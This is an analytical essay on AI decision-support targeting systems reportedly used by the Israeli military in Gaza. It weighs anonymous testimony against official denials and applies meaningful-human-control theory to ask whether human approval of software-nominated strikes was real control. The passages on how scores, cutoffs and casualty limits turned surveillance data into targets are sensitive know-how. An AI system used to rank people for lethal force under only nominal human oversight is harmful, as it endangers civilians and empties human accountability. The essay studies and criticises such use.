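# AI decision-support targeting in the Gaza war: whose reasons the system followed, and whether human approval was meaningful control

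## What was reported about the targeting systems, and how far it is established

On 7 October 2023, fighters led by Hamas, the armed movement that governed the Gaza Strip, attacked southern Israel, killing around 1,200 people and abducting about 240. Israel responded with a bombing campaign and a ground invasion. By September 2026, Gaza's health authorities had counted more than 73,000 Palestinians dead (Balmer, 2026, *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film*). During the war, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) has used software to help find people and buildings to attack. The best-known programs are Lavender, which reportedly scores people in Gaza by how similar they are to known militants, and the Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew), which reportedly proposes buildings and other structures as targets. Another tool, Where's Daddy?, reportedly alerts officers when a marked person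 enters the family home.

In every account, a person still had to approve each attack. Israeli intelligence officers have told journalists, on condition of anonymity, that this approval often took seconds and that commanders had set limits in advance on how many civilians a strike could kill. The military rejects most of this. The requirement for human approval does not settle whose reasons the strikes followed or whether that approval amounted to control. The answers depend on what happened, and much of the evidence for that is anonymous testimony.

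### Decision support and autonomous weapons

All three programs are decision-support systems, meaning software that recommends or ranks options for a human who formally decides. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets itself. Human Rights Watch (2024), which has long sought a treaty ban on autonomous weapons, does not count the Israeli tools among them, because a human makes the decision to attack and carries it out separately from the software. It warns that both kinds of system share a danger, because neither outsiders nor users can check how a machine-learning tool arrives at its output, and people tend to trust such output because it looks neutral, a tendency known as automation bias. The Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at the US military academy at West Point, also treats Lavender and Where's Daddy? as decision support.

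International humanitarian law, the law governing the conduct of war, applies to attacks with either kind of system. Its rule of distinction requires attackers to tell military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. The rule of precautions requires attackers to take all feasible steps to minimise incidental harm to civilians.

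### From data to strike

*‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) gives the fullest description of how the tools worked together. Yuval Abraham, an Israeli journalist, wrote it for the Israeli magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call, drawing on the accounts of six intelligence officers who had served in the war and had themselves used AI to produce targets. They said that in earlier wars the army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. For each target, an officer cross-checked the evidence of the man's rank by hand, found his address and contact details, and established when he was at home. After 7 October the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target of this kind, whatever his rank. The list grew from a few dozen names to tens of thousands, too many for officers to work through one at a time.

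The new process started with data from Israel's mass surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Lavender used this data to score almost every resident, and officers set the threshold above which a person became a nomination, meaning a proposed target that no human had yet approved. The Gospel did the equivalent for structures. Human Rights Watch, drawing on media reports, lists the Gospel's outputs as including tunnels and other military sites, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", which were large civilian buildings. According to analysts quoted in the press, the army attacked these buildings so that the shock would turn civilians against Hamas.

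A nomination then went to a reviewer, the officer who approved or rejected it. One of Abraham's sources said he spent about 20 seconds on each. Officers also needed an estimate of how many civilians would die. According to the sources, software took the number of people who had lived in a house before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood that seemed to have left, so a house of ten in a half-empty district counted as five. The strike could go ahead only if the estimate was within the casualty limit, the number of expected civilian deaths that command allowed for that class of target.

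Where's Daddy? and similar programs tracked thousands of people at once and sent an alert when one of them came home. A targeting officer marked the house, and the air force bombed it, usually at night and sometimes long after the alert. One officer recalled a case in which the system located a man at home at 8 p.m. and aircraft struck at 3 a.m. By then he had moved his family to another house, but two other families with children were in the building.

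The military describes a longer process that uses the software only at the start. In a statement first issued in June 2024 and last updated on 19 October 2026, the IDF (2024) wrote that an analyst must independently examine any suggestion from the Gospel and that an authorised intelligence officer must then approve the target. An operational commander, who is never the analyst, decides whether to strike after weighing legal, humanitarian and operational advice. The procedures also require a separate assessment of military advantage and civilian harm for each strike, and do not permit strikes by category. Where's Daddy? does not appear in this description.

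### The record since 2021

Israeli officers had promoted such tools in public before the war. In 2021 a "Brigadier General Y.S." published *The Human-Machine Team*, a book in English that described people as a "human bottleneck" in wartime, both in finding targets and in approving them. It included a short guide to building a "target machine" that could produce tens of thousands of targets, though its author held that humans would still decide whether to attack. Five people in Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence division, confirmed to Abraham that their commander had written the book, and Human Rights Watch names him as Yossi Sariel. The book does not mention Lavender, but it is evidence of intent because its author saw human approval as a source of delay as well as a safeguard.

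In February 2023 the head of the unit's data science and AI centre, "Colonel Yoav", gave a lecture at Tel Aviv University about a machine-learning tool that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said the army had first used it in the May 2021 fighting in Gaza. He also stressed that "people of flesh and blood take the decisions". Articles on the military's own website in 2020 and 2023 described a tool closely resembling the Gospel, and the 2023 article used that name.

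Reporting on the war's software began within days of the attack. On 16 October 2023 the New York Times described a command room in Beersheba where a map showed how much of the population had left each of 620 blocks of Gaza. The system tracked more than a million mobile phones, and a brigadier general acknowledged on the record that it was not perfect. +972 and Local Call published their investigation of the Gospel in November. The Guardian followed with an account based on intelligence sources and on official statements that had drawn little attention. The military was promoting the tool by mid-December, when OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported its claim that the Gospel identified enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties.

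Abraham's report on Lavender appeared on 3 April 2024. The Guardian ran its own story based on the same testimony, which +972 had shared with it, as Fortune (2024) noted the next day. The military set out the position it has held since in a reply that the newspaper printed in full, *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (The Guardian, 2024). It said Lavender is "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". It also said that analysts must verify each target themselves and that commanders judge proportionality for each strike.

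Other newsrooms then did their own reporting. The Washington Post, in an investigation that the NZ Herald reprinted, found that the army had exhausted the target bank it had compiled over years and used the Gospel to quickly generate hundreds more targets. In December 2024, the New York Times investigated the rules for strikes, and the Associated Press looked at the military's use of commercial American AI. Sophia Goodfriend wrote in the London Review of Books that her own sources had confirmed that Lavender, the Gospel and Where's Daddy? were widely used in Gaza.

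The newest testimony comes from *NAZA*, a documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor that premiered in Venice on 10 September 2026 and takes its title from the military's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. Abraham and Szor (2026), in *‘NAZA’*, say that they interviewed 24 soldiers over three years, most of them intelligence officers and all with their identities concealed. Ben Kimon (2026), in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*, reports that the military responded on 1 October with seven points of rebuttal, including that AI "has never independently selected targets to strike in the IDF".

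### How well each claim stands

Some of what was reported is generally agreed on, and some comes from only a few people. The table sorts the main claims by the evidence for them and by what the military has said about them.

| Claim | Support | The military's answer | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Gospel suggests structures to analysts and has done so since 2021 | IDF | Its own account | Confirmed by Israel |
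| Lavender exists and holds data on suspected militants | IDF, Abraham | Accepts this, but calls it a general-purpose database | Confirmed by Israel |
| Digital tools produce in days as many targets as once took a year | Officers' public remarks, cited by Human Rights Watch | Its own officers said so | Confirmed by Israel |
| A tracking tool signals when a marked person enters a given place | Abraham, Human Rights Watch, London Review of Books | No mention in its 2024 statements | Corroborated |
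| Software scores people by their likeness to known militants | Abraham; the 2023 lecture | Denies using AI to predict whether a person is a terrorist | Corroborated, but disputed |
| The army gave blanket approval to act on Lavender's nominations | Abraham's officers | Says every target needs independent examination | One set of anonymous sources; disputed |
| Reviewers of junior targets checked only that the person was male | Abraham's officers | Same answer | One set of anonymous sources; disputed |
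| Commanders fixed casualty limits by the target's rank | Abraham's officers; an interviewee in *NAZA* | Denies automatic authorisation for any fixed number | Disputed |

The number of outlets that carried a claim is a poor guide to how well supported it is. The Guardian's Lavender story used +972's interviews, and the Guardian also produced the film *NAZA*. Abraham worked on both the Lavender report and the film, and he and Szor write that they published some of the film's testimony almost at once in +972, Local Call and the Guardian. Some of the six Lavender officers may well be among the 24 in the film, so the two groups should not be counted as thirty separate witnesses. Much of the legal commentary depends on the same reporting. The Lieber Institute, for example, introduces its account of the tools with "according to media reports".

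Goodfriend's sources and Human Rights Watch's inquiry are more likely to provide separate support, though both have limits. Goodfriend's sources could include people who had also spoken to Abraham. She also describes the Gospel as a tool for working out where listed people live, whereas Abraham describes a system that marks buildings from which the army says militants operate. Human Rights Watch could confirm that the military uses a tool with the function of Where's Daddy?, but no other technical detail. It did find one piece of evidence that did not come from an anonymous officer. In May 2024 the source code of the military's public evacuation website contained, apparently by mistake, population figures and attack counts for each of the 620 blocks. The population figures were consistent with ten-year-old census data. Human Rights Watch could not definitively establish what the data was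 for, but it resembled what the press had reported about evacuation monitoring and included material for projecting civilian harm by area. This gives some support to the officers' account of automated casualty estimates, but does not show how anyone used such an estimate for a particular house.

The officers disagree on some points, especially dates. Abraham's sources place the blanket approval of Lavender about two weeks into the war, after staff had checked a sample of several hundred names. One of them, E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two and then stopped, mainly to save munitions. Another, A., remembered the permissive rules lasting for most of his service. A third said that everyone Lavender had marked was added to the tracking list only some weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza. People who served in different rooms at different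 times could be expected to differ like this, and the differences count against a rehearsed story. They also make it impossible to tell from this testimony how many strikes began with a Lavender nomination. Human Rights Watch could not document when and where the military used the tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence.

Most of the military's denials concern what its directives permit. An order can require independent examination even if officers hardly examine anything, so these denials leave much of the testimony unanswered. So does the word "independently" in the October 2026 rebuttal, because the officers Abraham interviewed said that humans approved the attacks but that the approval was empty. The two sides contradict each other directly only on policy. The officers say that the army itself authorised the sweeping use of Lavender's list and set the casualty limits,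 while the military says that no binding directive ever granted an automatic authorisation of that kind. Either the officers misunderstood their orders, or there were working instructions that the military does not count as binding directives, or one side's account is false.

The military's position is weaker on the scoring of people. It told the Guardian that it uses no AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". Fourteen months earlier, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre had described a tool "for finding new terrorists", with ranked results and a threshold. Human Rights Watch believes that this tool was either Lavender or another built on the same technology. If it was another tool, the statement that Lavender is only a database could still be true, but the broader denial would hold only if the army had given up that tool by 2024.

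The military has also argued that the people in *NAZA* saw too little to judge. According to Ben Kimon, its spokesperson's unit said that the interviewees usually knew only the early intelligence stages, while separate operational bodies plan and approve strikes. This is a serious objection to analysts' testimony about what commanders weighed, but it applies less well to some of the 2024 sources. A. and B. both served in target operation rooms, and another source said that he had personally authorised the bombing of hundreds of homes. The Venice festival's introduction to the film, La Biennale di Venezia's *Naza* (2026), describes its speakers as the people who "designed and operated" the systems, which is the film-makers' side of the disagreement.

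Outsiders have had no way to settle these disputes. Human Rights Watch sent the military detailed questions on 13 May 2024 and had received no reply when it published that September. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence institute RUSI, judged that the tools had served speed more than accuracy, but cautioned that nobody could fully verify the claims without access to the systems. Sylvia (2025) found that the military had still not granted that access. If the army kept logs of who approved each nomination, how long the check took and what casualty estimate the software gave, those logs would resolve most of the disputed rows in the table.

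## What it means for a human-machine system to follow reasons

Diplomats and campaigners were calling for meaningful human control over weapons before anyone had defined it in detail. The campaign group Article 36 stated the general principle that humans, not computers, should remain in control of decisions about lethal force and so bear moral responsibility for them. Many governments agreed, but the principle gave lawyers and engineers little guidance. Putting a person in the process does not by itself satisfy the principle, because that person's only task may be to press a button when a light comes on.

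Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, gave an account of control that much later work has adopted. They hold that a system is under meaningful human control when its behaviour responds to human reasons and at least one person understands both what it can do and their own responsibility for it. They wrote mainly about autonomous weapons, but they count human operators and the interfaces that support their decisions as parts of the system, so the account also covers decision-support software and the officers who approve the targets it nominates.

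### Guidance control

The account starts from a theory about individual people. In their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*, the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza asked what kind of control over an action makes a person morally responsible for it. As compatibilists, they held that people can be responsible for their actions even if those actions have ordinary causes. Since everyone's behaviour has causes, a compatibilist who excuses a hypnotised person must do so because of the kind of process that produced the behaviour.

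Fischer and Ravizza called the right kind of control guidance control. The process that leads to the action, which they called the mechanism, must be moderately responsive to reasons. It must be able to recognise strong reasons to act or hold back, and produce the matching behaviour, in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances. A man with severe agoraphobia may see someone in the street who needs help, know he ought to go, and still be unable to leave the house. He recognises the reason but cannot act on it, so he is not to blame. Strong drugs, some brain injuries and coercive threats can excuse people in the same way.

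The mechanism must also be the agent's own. A person makes it her own by taking responsibility for it, which means seeing that her decisions affect the world and that others may judge her for those effects, and having proper evidence for both beliefs. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has chosen to rely on chance and cannot blame the coin. By contrast, a victim of brainwashing may respond very well to reasons, but those reasons are somebody else's.

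### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended both requirements from a single mind to systems of people and machines. Responsiveness to reasons became their tracking condition, under which a decision-making system must "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many devices, models or levels of organisation stand between a human and the final effect. They do not specify who must be able to verify this, which matters when an army can inspect a system but outsiders cannot.

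Ownership became the tracing condition. Among the people who design, program, operate or deploy the system, there must be at least one who understands, or is in a position to understand, two things:

- what the system can do and what effects its use may have in the world;
- that others may have legitimate moral reactions to them because of those effects and the role they occupy.

The same person has to meet both parts of the tracing condition. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits well but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. Nobody then meets the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call this a responsibility gap.

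Tracing can lead back to an earlier moment. A drunk driver may be in no state to control the car when it hits someone, but the accident traces back to a sober decision to drink before driving. With complex machines, tracing can also lead to other people. When two aircraft come dangerously close, the pilots normally defer to an automatic collision-avoidance system. A pilot has a duty to check beforehand, or to have others check, that the cockpit will let him do what he ought to do. Responsibility for a collision can trace back to the pilot if he neglected this duty, or to the designers if he did his part and they failed to understand their own system.

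A signature is therefore weak evidence that the person who signed is responsible. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, add that a person's responsibility should be proportional to their ability and authority to control the system. Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, warn that a person with too little time or information to decide becomes a scapegoat for faults in the system's design.

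### The counterfactual test

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took the idea of tracking from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who used it to explain knowledge. Nozick held that a true belief counts as knowledge only if it follows the facts, meaning that the person would hold it if it were true and would not hold it if it were false. Their military example is a method for checking whether children are present at a target. The method tracks this fact if it would report children if they were there and would not report them if they were absent.

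The same form works for actions. Let R be a reason and A the action it calls for. A system tracks R when both of these statements are true:

- If R held, the system would do A.
- If R did not hold, the system would not do A.

In logical notation these are R □→ A and ¬R □→ ¬A. The boxed arrow marks a claim about what would happen if things were different. An ordinary "if … then" statement in logic is weaker because it counts as true whenever its first half is false. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare tracking to a thermometer, whose mercury moves with the temperature but not with the humidity. Similarly, a person who takes a new job if and only if it pays more is tracking money.

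A system can produce correct results without tracking the right thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies without error. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the classifier was detecting the snow. It would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not demand perfection, since machine-learning systems work with probabilities, but someone has to decide how much reliability is enough for a given purpose.

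Suppose an army's software flags a warehouse as a rocket store because lorries visit it after dark. A reviewer with no other information approves the strike, and aircraft destroy the building, which did contain rockets. If an aid agency had been storing flour there, delivered by the same lorries at the same hours, the software would still have flagged the warehouse and the reviewer would still have approved the strike. The army hit a rocket store, but its system fails the test because it selected the building for its lorry traffic.

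Now suppose that thirty displaced people had moved into the warehouse that afternoon. Their presence is a reason to call off the strike. For the system to track that reason, someone in it has to learn that they are there, and that information has to change the decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call this a dual tracking relation. It fails at the first step if nobody looks at the building after midday, and at the second if a drone operator reports the people but nobody who receives the report has the authority to cancel the strike.

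The test can also help identify whose reasons a strike follows. Suppose that the army's orders allow up to twenty expected civilian deaths for a strike on a rocket store, that observers count the people inside correctly, and that the strike would kill them all. The strike goes ahead if ten people are inside but not if thirty are. Now suppose that ten people are inside and a more cautious reviewer takes over. If she has one minute for each case and a form whose only question is whether the count is within the limit, the strike still goes ahead. If the commander then lowers the limit to five, it does not. The strike therefore tracks the commander's limit rather than the judgement of the reviewer who signed for it.

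The procedure has to stay fixed while the reasons vary. If the procedure in use gave the reviewer a minute, it is no defence that she might have had an hour under a different one. Fischer and Ravizza made the same point about individuals, for whom imagining other circumstances is a way to find out what the actual mechanism is disposed to do.

For the same reason, a long run of approvals proves little by itself. A reviewer who approves everything may be careless, or may have received only sound nominations. Telling which requires knowing what happened to faulty nominations, or how strikes changed when orders or information changed. Researchers can run such tests directly on some machines. *CARE Drive* (2026) describes a method for checking whether the decisions of AI models used in automated driving respond systematically to explicit human reasons. Investigators cannot rerun a war, so they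 have to rely on records of past decisions.

People's own sense of control is a poor substitute for such records. In *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024) analysed interviews with 99 users of Tesla's driving software. They found 26 instances in which drivers felt safe about the car's braking, but in seven of these the car had not braked as the driver wanted. Some of the drivers felt safe because they could quickly take over, which is a reasonable basis for confidence only when the person has time to intervene.

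### From near reasons to distant ones

Several reasons can explain a single action. A car turns right because the driver wants to leave the motorway, get home, sleep well and do her job properly the next day. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) arranged such reasons on a scale from near ("proximal") to distant ("distal"), according to how closely they influence a system's behaviour. Near reasons are usually simple and come shortly before the behaviour, like the intention to brake. Distant reasons are broader, form earlier and take effect through nearer ones. For example, the driver carries out her plan to get home through a series of turns and changes of speed.

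They combined philosophical work on intentions with a traffic psychologist's division of driving into planning, manoeuvring and basic operation, then extended the scale beyond the driver to norms and values. The people who hold the reasons typically range from drivers at the near end to governments and society at the far end. The scale is continuous, and any division into layers is a matter of convenience. Suryana and colleagues, for instance, use operational, tactical, strategic and moral layers. Only the relative order of the reasons matters, so an operator on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars has the nearest reasons to its movements, even though each command takes about 14 minutes to arrive.

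Mecacci and Santoni de Sio used the scale to analyse a fatal crash in 2016, in which a Tesla on autopilot hit a lorry crossing the road. The car responded well to the driver's nearest reasons, since it would have braked if he had pressed the pedal, but it did not respond to his more distant plan to arrive safely. Its sensors missed the lorry, and it could not recognise that he was not going to intervene, so it did not stop itself. They concluded that more automation can sometimes give people more control, if it makes the system more responsive to the reasons that matter.

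Mecacci and Santoni de Sio did not apply their scale to armies. Van Diggelen and colleagues, who work at the Dutch research organisation TNO, come closest to a military version when they argue that a chain of command has no single moral decision-maker. They cite an analysis that divides the path to an attack into 24 stages, starting with the political decision to go to war. The table applies Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's scale to a targeting process, from the nearest layer to the most distant. Its six layers and examples do not appear in their work.

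| Layer | Whose reasons | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | The reviewing officer | This phone may belong to the suspect's brother |
| Commander's intent (the purpose a commander states for an operation) | The commander | Stop rocket fire on the border towns |
| Rules of engagement (orders on when, against whom and within what limits to use force) | Senior command | No strike on a rocket store if more than twenty civilians would die |
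| International humanitarian law | States, and the courts and lawyers who interpret the law | The expected civilian harm would be excessive |
| Political aims | The government | End the war before winter without losing allies |
| Society | The public at home and abroad, including the civilians affected | Nobody should die for living near a fighter |

The order is less certain for armies than for cars. Much of the law is older than the political aims of any particular war, so if age alone decided the order, the law would be further out than those aims. The table places it nearer because legal advice and rules of engagement apply it to individual strikes, whereas political aims mostly set the general direction. Rules of engagement may also come from an authority above the commander whose intent they limit.

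A more serious problem arises if a reason's distance is mistaken for its authority. Under Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's sample rule for a car, the car responds to the nearest reason that does not conflict with a more distant one. This lets safety laws override a driver's impatience. Applied to the table, the same rule would let a government's political aims override humanitarian law, which binds governments too. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offered the rule as one of several possible policies and left the choice to public debate. An army would need a different rule, in which humanitarian law limits both the nearer and the more distant reasons.

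Civilians in a war zone have no place in the chain of command, so their reasons can affect a strike only indirectly. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio imagine a comparable case, in which a driver named John wants to pass the scene of an accident without stopping. His car overrides him, pulls over and calls for help, because its designers gave the legal duty to rescue priority over his plans. The victims have no access to the car's controls, so their interests affect what it does only through the law and the designers' choices. In war, civilians' interests would likewise have to enter the decision through the law, an order or a reviewer's conscience.

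### When the layers come apart

Reasons at different layers can conflict. A commander may want a strike tonight because the rockets will be gone by morning, while the law requires checks that take until noon. A reviewer may doubt a target that meets every formal requirement. A system's behaviour in these cases helps show which layer's reasons it follows, because when all the layers favour the same action, it behaves the same way whichever layer it follows.

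A system can perform well on individual decisions and still fail to follow broader reasons. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, give the example of an AI agent that handles a professor's correspondence. It declines meetings only for reasons she would accept, such as a taken slot or a minor topic. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week the refusals fall mostly on them, contrary to her commitment to supervise them. No single refusal reveals the problem. The same could happen in a bombing campaign. Fifty strikes that each kill 18 people would all fall within a limit of 20 per strike, but together they would kill 900 people, which the government might have rejected if asked to approve it as one decision.

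A system can also track distant reasons and miss near ones. In the invented warehouse strike, it stayed within the commander's limit but did not respond to the reviewer. Missing near reasons is not always a defect. Van Diggelen and colleagues distinguish prior control, which people exercise before a moral problem arises, from real-time control, which they exercise during it. People have time to think when they exercise prior control, but the latest information is available only in real time, when there may be too little time to consider it. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend making as many moral decisions as possible in advance and keeping the ability to adjust at the last minute. Wood (2025) goes further and argues that limits set beforehand can preserve control even over weapons that select targets with no human supervision.

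### Whose reasons count

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to track human reasons, but they do not specify whose. The reasons may be those of designers, programmers, legislators or policy-makers as well as operators. A system can therefore be under meaningful human control without always following its operator, if it sufficiently tracks the relevant reasons of someone else in the chain. It can also be under such control and serve bad ends. They describe a commander who knows that an autonomous weapon cannot comply with the laws of war but uses it in an unlawful attack to gain an advantage. In their view this attack meets both conditions, because the weapon responds to the commander's bad reasons and she is plainly culpable.

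On this reading the tracking condition demands rather little, because almost any organised bombing campaign follows somebody's reasons. How strict the condition is depends mostly on what "relevant" means in the definition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that deciding which reasons are relevant is a moral judgement, and that people who agree on the condition can disagree about whether a particular system meets it.

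Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, tried to narrow the choice by separating two senses of "reason". A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, usually a belief together with a desire. A normative reason is a fact that actually counts for or against the act. Someone who carries an umbrella because she wrongly expects rain has a motivating reason to carry it but no normative one. Either kind can be near or distant. A commander's belief that a campaign will bring peace is a distant motivating reason, and the fact that people are asleep in the warehouse is a near normative one.

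Veluwenkamp argued that control requires a system to track normative reasons. He drew on the cases that theories like Fischer and Ravizza's aim to explain, such as a drug addict with irresistible cravings. The addict acts on motivating reasons all the time, since she wants the drug and believes that it will bring relief. If responding to motivating reasons were enough for control, she would be in control. She is not, because she cannot respond to the facts that count against taking the drug. Meaningful human control gets much of its appeal from these theories, so Veluwenkamp concluded that it must use "reason" in the same sense.

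His distinction affects how to read testimony about targeting. Officers can give evidence about motivating reasons by reporting what moved them and what their orders were. Even if the strikes in Gaza followed the commanders' limits, as the officers' accounts suggest, that would not show whether those limits responded to the facts that counted for and against each strike.

Veluwenkamp also saw that his conclusion creates a problem. Some normative reasons are agent-relative, meaning that they depend on who has them. If I should visit a woman because she is my mother, a stranger does not share that reason. Other reasons are agent-neutral, meaning that they apply to everyone. Classical utilitarians, who hold that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness, believe that all moral reasons are agent-neutral. The presence of thirty people in a warehouse seems to be a reason for the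 reviewer, the commander and the minister equally, so a system that responds to it is not responding to any one person's reasons. Veluwenkamp gives the example of a weapon that always chooses the option with the fewest casualties. That aim may be admirable, but it does not help identify who is responsible if the weapon kills someone unjustly.

Veluwenkamp considered three solutions. The first is to deny that moral reasons are agent-neutral, but many ethical theories accept at least some that are. The second is to return to motivating reasons, which always belong to a particular person, but then the account loses the support it took from theories of individual responsibility. The third, which he preferred, is to stop using tracking to assign responsibility and to use only tracing for that purpose. This also gives a plausible result for the commander who knowingly launches an unlawful attack,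 a case he does not discuss. Her weapon would fail the tracking condition because it does not respond to the facts that make the attack wrong. She would still satisfy the tracing condition because she understands the weapon and knows that others may hold her to account.

Baum and colleagues tried to solve the same problem in 2026 while keeping the link between tracking and responsibility. They argue that roles turn general reasons into particular people's reasons. Everyone may have some reason to respect confidentiality, but a professor has a specific duty to do so as a member of her institution. A system that follows the duties of her role follows her reasons, and she can bear responsibility on that basis. They limit the claim to cases where someone holds such a role.

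This answer suits armies well because they assign duties by rank and post. A reviewer's role can include verifying the target, and a commander's can include weighing the expected harm to civilians. But the army also decides how much each role includes. If it reduces the reviewer's task to a single check, the role no longer gives the reviewer much reason to ask about anything else, and a system that ignores the reviewer's other doubts would still seem to respond to every reason the role includes. Role duties can support holding someone responsible only if a standard outside the army, such as humanitarian law, sets a minimum for what each role includes.

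## How the software turned data into nominated targets

A strike on a suspected militant began with a nomination, and the officers said software supplied most of the names. According to i24NEWS's *IDF* (2026), a military official said everyone interviewed in *NAZA* worked in the first of seven stages of targeting. That would put them where the software was in use, so the military's objection that they knew only the early stages does little to weaken their accounts of nomination.

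### From surveillance data to a score

Woodcock and Rehak (2026) say in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, an interview about their study of Lavender, that Israel's data on Gaza include satellite and drone images, phone locations, messages and call records, payments, and information about buildings and family ties. Balmer reports that officers in *NAZA* also described data from thousands of hacked mobile phones. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, a survey of military AI systems, give a shorter list for Lavender itself: call patterns, message records, social media connections and frequent changes of residence. They note that most public information about the system comes from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. The army has not published a list of the inputs or their weights.

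In machine learning, a feature is a measurable trait that software uses to tell cases apart. In *The Human-Machine Team*, the head of Unit 8200 wrote of "hundreds and thousands" of features that could raise a person's rating. Abraham quotes three of his examples: being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months, and moving house often. According to The Jerusalem Post, three people familiar with the systems gave the Washington Post similar examples and added having one's name appear in Hamas files. These features differ in strength as evidence. A name in a membership file bears directly on whether someone belongs to Hamas, while a WhatsApp group may include a militant's cousins and neighbours. The commander expected people to choose the features at first and the machine to find its own later. The officers using the system might then be unable to explain why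 one man scored higher than another.

Most classification software learns from confirmed examples of both groups it has to separate. The army had files on some militants but no comparable list of confirmed non-militants. Human Rights Watch used the February 2023 lecture by the head of Unit 8200's AI centre to identify the method as positive-unlabelled learning, which does not need such a list. The software receives a small set of confirmed cases (the positives) and a large set of people whose status nobody has established. It finds features that are more common among the confirmed cases, then searches for them in everyone else. The unlabelled set contains both civilians and undiscovered militants, and the software has no direct way to tell them apart.

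One standard version of the method shows what has to be true for the result to be a probability. From a person's data x, the software estimates g(x), the chance that this person is on the list of known militants. The army wants p(x), the chance that the person is a militant at all. If the known militants are a random sample of all militants, then

p(x) = g(x) / c

where c is the share of all militants whom the army already knows. Suppose g(x) is 0.08 for some man. If the army knows one militant in ten, his probability of being a militant is 0.8. If it knows one in five, the same data give 0.4. The answer depends on an estimate of how many militants remain undiscovered, which is hard to check during a war.

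The army has not said which version it used, but the random-sample condition looks doubtful in Gaza. B., a senior officer among Abraham's sources, said that before the war Israel did not routinely track junior operatives and did not know who they were. If so, the confirmed cases would over-represent senior or well-documented men, while the software was mainly meant to find junior ones, who may use their phones differently. Human Rights Watch concluded that the method relies largely on guesswork when applied to a whole population. The IDF says that its tools draw on intelligence that analysts have already assessed and categorised, and that it regularly updates and verifies Lavender's data. Accurate records would reduce some errors but would not make a skewed set of examples representative.

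Lavender reportedly gave almost every resident a score from 1 to 100. Abraham describes the score as the likelihood that the person is a militant, while Rehak describes it as a statistical likeness to the known cases, converted to a scale. Under Abraham's description, four out of five people with a score of 80 would be militants. A measure of likeness would only rank people, so the share of militants among those near the top would remain unknown.

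The military disputes that Lavender works this way, and in October 2026 it repeated that the system is only a database (Shapiro 2026, *NAZA used Gaza war evidence from staff not fully qualified to testify*). Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), which compares the press and military accounts, notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. The two descriptions also conflict less than they seem to, because a database can store a score beside each name. Wood and colleagues describe Lavender as both a database of people and a system that ranks them. The Washington Post's three sources also give some support for the score, although they may overlap with Abraham's. They dated the program to 2020, whereas Abraham's report presents it as developed for the current war.

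### How the definition of a target widened

Officers reportedly set the cutoff, the score above which a person was nominated as a target. Abraham's report does not identify which officers did so during the war, but B. said that on days when no target had a high enough rating, the army attacked at a lower cutoff. He said superiors were demanding more targets and "really shouted at us".

If B. is right, the cutoff changed with the demand for targets. A man with a score of 70 could be below the cutoff one day and nominated the next without anything about him changing. (The score is invented, since no source gives an actual cutoff.) According to RUSI, with a good system, a high threshold lowers the risk of killing misidentified civilians, while a low one could make a campaign effectively indiscriminate.

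Much of the demand for targets came from an earlier decision. According to the officers, the army had extended its bombing of homes from senior commanders to every member of Hamas's military wing. The IDF told the Guardian that its legal policy on attacking members of armed groups did not change during the war. Both can be true, because the officers described a change in whom the army chose to bomb at home, not in whom it considered a lawful target.

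An internal Israeli database gives an idea of how large the change was. AURDIP's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, a repost of a 2025 investigation, reports that the database listed 750 senior Hamas operatives. Four of Abraham's six sources said that Lavender had marked some 37,000 people, most of them junior. That is about 50 times as many. B. called 37,000 the system's peak and said the total "changed all the time", depending on where the army set the bar for being a Hamas operative. The military denies that any such kill list existed, though it puts Hamas's strength at "tens of thousands of militants".

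B. said that the army sometimes defined an operative more broadly, and that Lavender then began to mark police officers and civil defence workers, who carry out rescues and fight fires. He thought it was a shame to waste bombs on them because they helped the Hamas government but did not really endanger soldiers. Another source said that Lavender had marked some minors. Operatives were normally over 17, the source said, but that "was not a condition".

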